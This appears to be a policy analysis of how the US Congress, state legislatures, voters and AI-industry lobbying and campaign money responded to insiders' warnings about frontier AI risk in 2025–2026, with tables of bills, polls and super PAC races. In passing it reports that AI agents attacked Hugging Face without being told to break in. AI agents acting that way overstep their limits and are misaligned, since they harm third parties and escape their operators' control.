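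Hawley took a different route from most of his party. His bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control, and they were pressing leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). He was also preparing a bill with Democrat Chris Murphy to make companies liable for harm done by AI agents they had designed recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* notes that he didn't claim to know whether AI threatens humanity. The liability bill doesn't depend on the answer, because liability applies only after harm occurs. Although Hawley took the danger seriously, he rejected the antitrust exemption that company executives wanted as a remedy.

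At the same hearing, fellow Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott said the country had to stay competitive with China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) used this point to argue against Hawley's plan, saying that heavy penalties would discourage development during a contest with a rival and that the hacker is to blame, not the toolmaker. Its comparison with a getaway car works for misuse but not for the Hugging Face attack, where nobody had told the agents to break in.

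### The bills side by side

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who objected or resisted, and why | Rung on the ladder of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats in the Senate | No objector named | Supports inquiry and disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Some Democrats: override of state laws | Disclosure duty, with outside audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | No floor vote | Release restriction |
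| AI Emergency Button Act | 1 Republican | Republican (Paul): too broad, too little study | Security measure |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | 1 Democrat | Republican (Cruz): ground not reported | Security measure |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Negotiators split over testing; Democrat (Cantwell) wary of overriding state laws | Release restriction |
| Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | No floor vote | Security measure |
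| Hawley and Murphy liability plan | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Republicans stressed competition with China | None: liability after harm |
| Sanders and Casar pause | 1 independent, 1 Democrat | Republican (Speaker Mike Johnson): China | Training halt |

Republicans sponsored or helped to write seven of the nine proposals, all except Warner's bill and the proposed halt. Even support for a halt does not divide neatly by party. It comes from one wing of the Democratic side and from a few people outside Congress on the right, such as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who spoke at the same September event on AI as Bernie Sanders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's bill, which has disclosure duties and no pause, as an example of his party's work on AI. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes Democrats as generally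 favouring stricter regulation but both parties as internally divided.

The China argument also appears unevenly in the table. Republicans used it against a halt and, less directly, against liability. The recorded objections to milder measures, from Paul and Cantwell, concerned breadth and state laws. The threshold model predicts roughly this pattern, since the fear of losing to a rival matters most for the remedies that slow companies down most. But nine proposals are a small sample, and Cruz's reasons for blocking Warner are missing.

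In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objected. The vote came after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had generated large numbers of sexually exploitative images (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because the harm had already happened, senators did not need to trust a researcher's forecast.

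Party lines can also form quickly around a bill with broad support. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would ask state utility regulators to consider making companies pay for the power infrastructure that data centres need. Later that month all but four Senate Democrats voted to block it, and the 57 to 43 result fell short of the 60 votes needed. Chuck Schumer, their leader, called it a fraud because no company would have to comply, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. One of the bill's champions, Ohio Republican Jon Husted, was in a close race for re-election. The bill was just as optional when House Democrats voted for it, so the approaching election probably explains much of the change.

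### Laws in the states

State legislatures did pass binding rules on frontier models, and here party looks more important. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, signed the RAISE Act in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois, which Democrats also control, later enacted its own frontier law.

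Republican states have regulated other uses of AI. In June 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott signed a law whose bans include developing AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed safety and transparency duties for frontier developers. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leadership that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. This makes it hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from Republican voters or legislators and how much from a Republican president who can pressure his own party's officials.

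### The November election

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats also flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, so more states may soon write laws on frontier AI.

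*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter frightened by Coxon could both give that answer. So could someone who wanted more data centres. An Associated Press-NORC poll shortly before the election found that only 17% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, which could have produced a Democratic wave even if AI had played no part. The election changed who will run Congress, but it is weak evidence that voters want any particular response to insiders' warnings.

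Members of both parties formed a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and by Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act. More than two dozen members joined. They plan to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions, to quickly find out what went wrong and inform Congress.

Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, the danger insiders had been stressing since July. The rewrite addresses the main Democratic complaint, but the bill may lose its Republican co-author. A Democratic House can pass it without him, but it would probably need Republican votes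 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

Democrats disagree about how to organise Congress's work on AI. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration after a scandal involving the chipmaker's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Members also promised oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

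The Nvidia affair produced the broadest agreement of the autumn. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. President Trump had allowed some sales and had personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Leaders of both parties were willing to oppose him and constrain an American AI company when the measure was aimed at China.

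### Party, the floor or the president

Safety bills in Congress have not come mainly from Democrats, as they would if party explained who acts on warnings. Bills also failed in 2023 and 2024, when Schumer ran the Senate floor and a Democrat was president. Hickok and Rotenberg list bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data that failed despite support in both parties. They partly blame Schumer's decision to hold nine closed-door forums with technology executives and others instead of public hearings, while Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Republicans also controlled the House, so Schumer could not have passed much alone.

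Control of the Senate floor better explains the lack of votes. Just before the 2026 election, Republican leaders held roll calls on data centres and on share trading by members of Congress, but none on frontier safety. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, said on 15 September that he saw no AI proposal ready for a vote and mentioned the tight timetable. Several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch that day, a week after Coxon's posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the pending bills to move. Kennedy and Warner had to ask for unanimous consent because their bills had no floor time, so a single senator could block either bill.

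This doesn't settle why leaders used floor time as they did. Trump's opposition is a likely reason, since a majority leader gains little by using scarce floor time on a bill that divides his members and that the president may veto. But Thune was negotiating a release restriction while Trump called the danger a hoax, and Congress had already defied the White House over the moratorium. Trump's position seems to have slowed leaders without determining what they would consider. Because Trump and the leaders of both chambers were Republicans throughout 2025 and 2026, evidence from those years can't separate their influence much further.

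From January, Democrats will choose what gets a vote in Congress, while Trump keeps the veto. They will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and Grassley, Hawley and Kennedy have sponsored relevant bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Disclosure duties or a shutdown requirement might attract that many if there is another accident like the Hugging Face attack. A training halt, which had no Republican sponsor in 2026, would need Trump to change his mind.

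## What polls and survey experiments show about the China argument and party

Any Republican senator who helps Democrats pass an AI safety bill next year will have to defend it to voters who have heard that regulation would let China win. If people turned against AI rules when someone mentioned China or the president called the danger a hoax, Congress's failure to act on insiders' warnings might simply reflect public opinion.

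An ordinary poll may show that people who worry about China want fewer rules on AI, but not that the worry is the reason, since those people may also be older or more conservative. To find out, researchers need an experiment that varies what people read about China.

### Experiments on the China argument

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an experiment of this kind in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so it is history more than a guide to opinion now. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the research group that ran the survey, describes the design. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Three groups then read a short news article as well:

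- One article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- Another warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. People weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The other articles had little effect, so reading the case for staying ahead of China did not make people more eager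 to compete.

This doesn't prove that race framing is weak, because even the people who read no article had read about the arms race. Zhang and Dafoe measured what an extra argument adds once people already have the race in mind. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, so his article is the closest to an insider's warning, but it differed from Hawking's in its appeal as well as its speaker, and nobody can tell which made the difference.

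The China argument appears more persuasive in a poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group. Its pollsters asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it, with Republicans and Democrats two points apart on limits. Afterward, 50% still preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

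The argument therefore seems to have moved about one person in seven towards speed. The project's summary gives no date or sample size, and it mentions no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. Some respondents may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollsters wanted. Respondents also seem to have heard only one side, and they could have reacted differently if they had just read that China might steal an American model.

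In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a much larger experiment on what kind of regulation people want. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose between the two proposals and rated each one. Because the features vary independently in this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can estimate how much each one matters.

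A proposal that favoured safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that favoured innovation, roughly 56% against 44%. The other two features, government or company control and national or international rules, had about a quarter of that effect. Americans were among those who most strongly preferred safety. They also preferred government control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. People in China leaned towards safety too, but the difference could have been chance.

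In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people preferred, or to whether they wanted AI regulated at all. People who considered AI risky wanted safety more. If the same is true of Americans hearing an insider's warning, whether they believe the danger is real should matter more than whether they are on the left or right. But "left" and "right" mean different things in the seven countries, so the combined result could hide a disagreement between Democrats and Republicans. The study also measured people's sense of risk without changing it, so it can't show that a warning that raised it would also raise support for safety.

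Ideology seems to matter in some places. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a German government survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI was strongly associated with political alignment and with whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. This is a correlation in one country, measured before the main American arguments began, but it is a reason not to assume that AI stays outside ordinary politics.

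Neither Zhang and Dafoe nor Lundgren and Tallberg tested how people respond to an insider's warning. A researcher could do so by showing people a passage from Jacob Coxon's thread, telling some that a former Anthropic researcher wrote it and others that a Democratic activist did. A random half would also see a sentence about China.

### How the wording moves the answer

Polls that ask only whether American leadership in AI matters make the public appear to agree with the White House. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research institute RAND, reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed in the spring of 2025 rated its importance at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. RAND concluded that the public broadly shared the administration's view of a race for dominance. But the question didn't mention any tradeoffs, and few people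 object to their country being first at something if they don't have to give anything up for it.

Poll results change considerably when people can reject the premise that AI is a race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, found that in June 2026 77% of Americans thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. A month earlier American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, had YouGov ask 1,000 registered voters about winning the AI race with China. A quarter chose the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress", and only about half said that winning was important. The questions differ in other ways, including an option to be unsure, but the 27-point gap is too large to be sampling error. Many people who say that leadership matters probably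 don't think of AI as a race until someone describes it that way.

Making people choose between leadership and safety changes the result again. Fox News pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to managing AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. The samples and dates differ from RAND's, so the comparison isn't exact. Both results can be true, because someone can value a US lead in AI but value safety more.

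The polling firm Change Research avoided that problem by asking both questions in one survey. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of voters in March 2025 wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. A majority of the same sample also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Swartz again found majority support for stricter rules in April 2026, when the question said that China might take the lead.

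Two Fox News polls show that mentioning China can change which age groups are more cautious about AI. In December 2025, when the question mentioned China, voters aged 65 and over were more inclined than young voters to forge ahead. In May 2026, the same two polling firms asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, without mentioning China in that choice. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 88% of the oldest voters put protection first, compared with 66% of those under 30. Age groups in a sample of about 1,000 are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. One explanation is that older people want both protection and American leadership, and that the mention of China made them think of leadership.

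| Source | Sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful, controlled approach, or going as fast as possible to be first | 75% of each party chose the careful approach |
| Swartz, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
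| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead may pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% for protection |
| America's New Majority Project | Not given | Limits, or the fastest possible development, after considering the threat from China | 50% to 33% for limits |

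Sponsors also affect how questions are worded. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, commissioned the 2024 poll. It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, so a voter afraid of China had a good reason to choose it. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members worry that AI will take their work, paid for the survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Neither poll would be convincing alone, but Fox News, which has a mostly conservative audience and hires one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its polls, found much the same.

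Support for strict rules looks weakest in the poll that focused most on China. This fits the idea that framing AI as a race with China reduces support for such rules, though most of the support remains.

### Where Republicans and Democrats differ

The gap between the parties varies from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on the question.

In a September 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). In June and July, 68% of 1,320 adults said the same, a change small enough to be chance, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence*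 (2026).

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation (Balara, May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
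| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February and March 2026) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The last question names two politicians, and the answers mostly reflect opinions of Trump. The question about the government's record names nobody, but some Republicans may be reluctant to criticise that record because the government is Trump's. These comparisons are consistent with party-cue theory but do not prove it, because the questions also differ in subject. The 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas Annenberg tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about 75 points.

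The Associated Press-NORC poll provides the best available check on whether Trump's own posts swayed Republicans. Interviews began on 24 September, ten days after he called an AI takeover a hoax, and 54% of Republicans still said that AI was moving too fast. If they had followed Trump as closely as the students in Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiment followed their parties, that figure should have been much lower. But nobody had asked Republicans the same question just before the posts, so the figure may have been higher in August or may not have changed.

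Republican support for AI regulation may have fallen between Change Research's two surveys. In March 2025, a majority in each party supported stricter rules. For April 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, so support could have dropped from a majority to a plurality. The difference could also come from the wording, because the 2025 question mentioned global competitiveness and the 2026 question mentioned losing the lead to China.

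Age divides people at least as much as party does on the race. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over call American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. That 30-point gap is larger than the 20-point gap between the parties. Older Americans vote at higher rates than young ones, so politicians who listen to likely voters will hear more support for winning the race than there is among the public as a whole.

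In May 2026 six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In the New Majority poll 74% of respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to honour an agreement to limit AI.

Fear of China can also lead people to support restrictions. In an American Compass poll that gave arguments for and against selling advanced AI chips to China, half of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans wanted to ban all such sales, some of which the Trump administration was allowing. The think tank campaigns for a ban, but its question seems reasonably balanced, and the result matches the agreement between party leaders in Congress after the Nvidia affair.

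### Slower, but not stopped

Support for AI rules doesn't imply support for halting training. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September, about a week after Coxon's resignation. Respondents said that AI development should slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. More wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, though most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. Views didn't closely follow party.

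People can want to slow down AI and stay ahead of China without contradicting themselves. Someone who believes America has a comfortable lead could want it to use some of that lead on safety, although few Americans seem to believe this. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while Trump says America leads by a lot. Others may want China to slow down as well. Many people probably want both a slowdown and a lead over China, and have never had to choose.

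The survey also suggests that the public finds warnings about misuse easier to believe than warnings about loss of control. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, but even more people worried that others would use models to cause harm. Washington has likewise acted more readily on misuse than on loss of control. Still, most people took both dangers seriously while the president was denying one of them.

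The Associated Press-NORC poll had similar results. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control. However, respondents did not have to choose between the two priorities, and "human control" is hard to oppose. Officials could claim to satisfy it with a shutdown button, an incident report or a halt.

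Poll questions about stopping AI also do not ask about a halt to training, which would leave today's chatbots running. People who refuse to give up AI might accept such a halt. Without a question that describes one, the polls show public support for a slower pace, which is closer to Dario Amodei's request in September than to Bernie Sanders's pause or Trump's refusal to slow development. Guarding model weights would not satisfy someone who thinks AI is developing too fast. Both September polls came before the warnings of October and November, so opinion may have changed since.

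### Why officials can disagree with their voters

Officials agree more than the public does on framing AI as a race with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", as Abiri notes, a position close to that of Republicans such as Ted Cruz. American Compass found that only 39% of Democratic voters called winning the race important. Part of the difference may come from who holds office. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did, and most members of Congress fit that description.

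If voters of both parties accept stricter AI rules, public opinion alone can't be what keeps Congress from acting on warnings. Republican politicians who oppose such rules are not simply following their voters, at least on the questions pollsters have asked. There are two serious objections to this argument, though.

AI ranks low among many voters' priorities. A Republican who wants tighter rules but votes based on prices gives a senator no reason to provide them, while a company that cares mostly about those rules can give the senator several reasons not to. In the September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, and the rest divided almost evenly between the parties. Politicians who ignore the subject therefore lose few voters to the other side. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, draws the opposite conclusion, that either party could gain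 by convincing people it has the right approach. He may be right, but a party would gain only if people voted on the issue.

The November exit poll is some evidence against this reply, but Annenberg's two surveys suggest that opposition to data centres explains much of the poll's result. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to building a data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI barely moved. Both surveys ended before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the accidents and Coxon's thread may since have changed what voters care about.

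The other reply is that trade-off questions are hypothetical. Respondents who choose strict rules don't lose a job or see a Chinese company overtake an American one as a result, and the questions don't specify how large the loss would be. People also agree on caution more than on who should enforce it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Legislators also disagree about who should test models.

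Opponents of a bill would keep raising China in a real campaign, so the 50% who still wanted limits after considering that threat are probably a better guide than the 80% in the Fox News polls. Supporters would also get to reply, but the New Majority poll does not seem to have included a reply from them. Even at 50%, support for limits was 17 points higher than support for speed, so a senator who votes against limits can't say that voters forced the decision.

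## What lobbying and campaign money show

Companies might force senators to oppose limits on AI even if voters don't. They and their investors spend political money mainly on lobbyists, who press officials, and on committees that advertise for or against candidates. Federal law requires them to disclose much of this spending, although some passes through nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

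### Lobbying in Washington

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. They total $5.79 million, less than the headline's $7.5 million, a figure from a watchdog group. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so comparisons with it are approximate.

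OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its total for the same months of 2025, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple its 2025 total, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). These sums are still modest for technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

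More than 500 organisations lobbied Washington on AI in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). That was nearly twice as many as in 2023 but about the same as in 2024, so an increase in the number of organisations lobbying doesn't explain why policy changed when Trump took office.

The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. Anthropic's include chip export controls and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, copyright and antitrust protection for companies that share information. A company can list a bill without supporting it, and a declared payment doesn't show that any decision changed, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. The filings are good evidence of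 a company's priorities and of which offices it contacted, but they don't record what its lobbyists asked for.

Anthropic's experience suggests that spending is only weakly linked to favourable treatment. It outspent OpenAI throughout 2026, yet the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from its executives. Some of the spending was probably a response to these actions.

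### The election committees

A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest, started in August 2025 and wants a single federal AI framework that would override stricter state laws. In its first report to the Federal Election Commission, it reported receiving $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have given $50 million in total, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

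The network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025 alone, but its committees had disclosed only about $81 million by late November 2026. The rest may be pledges or money for its affiliated nonprofit. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

The opposing group, Public First, is run by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Anthropic gave Public First's parent nonprofit $40 million in two payments, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*, and the company's employees gave another $5.3 million to AI-related political groups and candidates. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, gave $7,000 to each of several candidates.

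Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's first $20 million donation to influence federal elections, Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections — despite what everyone thought*. The money could still pay for policy work, which would free other donors' money for campaigns. Most of those donors are secret, which is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent.

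| Race | Industry-backed spending | Spending by groups that want stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Bores from Public First | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | About $5 million for Republican Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th district | Over $300,000 for Democrat Jared Moskowitz, in the primary | About $860,000 for Republican Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
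| Montana's 1st district | Over $500,000 for Republican Aaron Flint | Guardrails Alliance, another group, opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 4th district, Democratic primary | None listed | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |

The sums for Public First's candidates come from Citation Needed's *Public First*, and run to 22 October.

Bores, a state legislator, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. The group's adverts mostly avoided his AI policies and attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by about four percentage points. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists reasons for the loss other than the group's money, though the money might have made the difference in a race that close. The retiring congressman and the governor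 endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg supported him with at least $10 million. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules also outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from AI companies on either side.

November's defeats are even weaker evidence of what the money can do, because the committees had mostly stopped spending by then. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future also gave most of its support to candidates who were likely to win anyway, so a list of winners it backed would exaggerate its influence.

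The better argument for Leading the Future's influence is that it deters legislators from proposing bills. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown lost, and other politicians could see that the same might happen to them. This effect is hard to measure because spending records don't show which bills legislators decided not to propose. There is some evidence against a strong effect. A month after Bores lost, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and in November Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

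By late June, AI committees favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million and those favouring the industry $22 million, according to Fortune. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which is wrong about these committees but closer to the truth about personal wealth. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to help Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. They also have interests other than AI, so nobody can say how much of that was about AI rules.

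Neither main network campaigned for a halt to AI training. They mainly disagree about safety rules and whether federal law should override state law, so even the money spent in support of taking insiders' warnings seriously goes toward remedies milder than a halt.

### How companies used the China argument

One of the first adverts from the super PAC Leading the Future, in December 2025, backed Texas Republican Chris Gober. It praised his support for technology investment in the race to beat China and didn't mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The group also argued that the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win" (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

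Companies had been invoking competition with China for years. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which reports both examples, argues that companies helped turn a questionable story into an assumption officials no longer examine.

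The clearest evidence comes from early 2025, when companies sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, even for looser copyright limits on training data, a dispute largely between AI companies and American writers and artists. Anthropic's submission also cited competition with China, but it asked for government testing of models and tighter controls on chip exports. The Action Plan included fewer rules, government evaluation of frontier models and stricter enforcement of chip controls, so there was something in it for each company.

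Officials may have held this view without company influence. At a Senate hearing in 2016, Ted Cruz warned that giving up leadership in AI to China and Russia could harm national security (Mollenkamp, *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*). The next year, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which gave American officials a reason for concern independent of lobbying. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China, at a cost to Nvidia. Transformer attributes that policy largely to officials with backgrounds in research institutes, though some of those institutes shared a funder with OpenAI.

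Both accounts can be partly right. Officials seem to have believed early on that the US was in a race with China, while companies competed to tell them which policies the race required. Republican Brett Guthrie cited the race to argue for faster permits, and Democrat Gregory Meeks cited it to argue for limits on chip sales. If belief in a race determined policy, the two should have agreed more often.

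Appointments can bring the industry's views into government. David Sacks had invested in AI companies before he became Trump's adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They may have believed what they said about China, but nobody had to lobby them to see the issue as an investor would, and that kind of influence doesn't appear in any filing.

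### California's SB 1047

In 2024, AI company insiders and their employers took opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, warning that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure.

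OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, partly for national security reasons. Anthropic, which had secured changes to the bill, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to object because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

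Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models might hold back useful innovation and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not base his argument on China.

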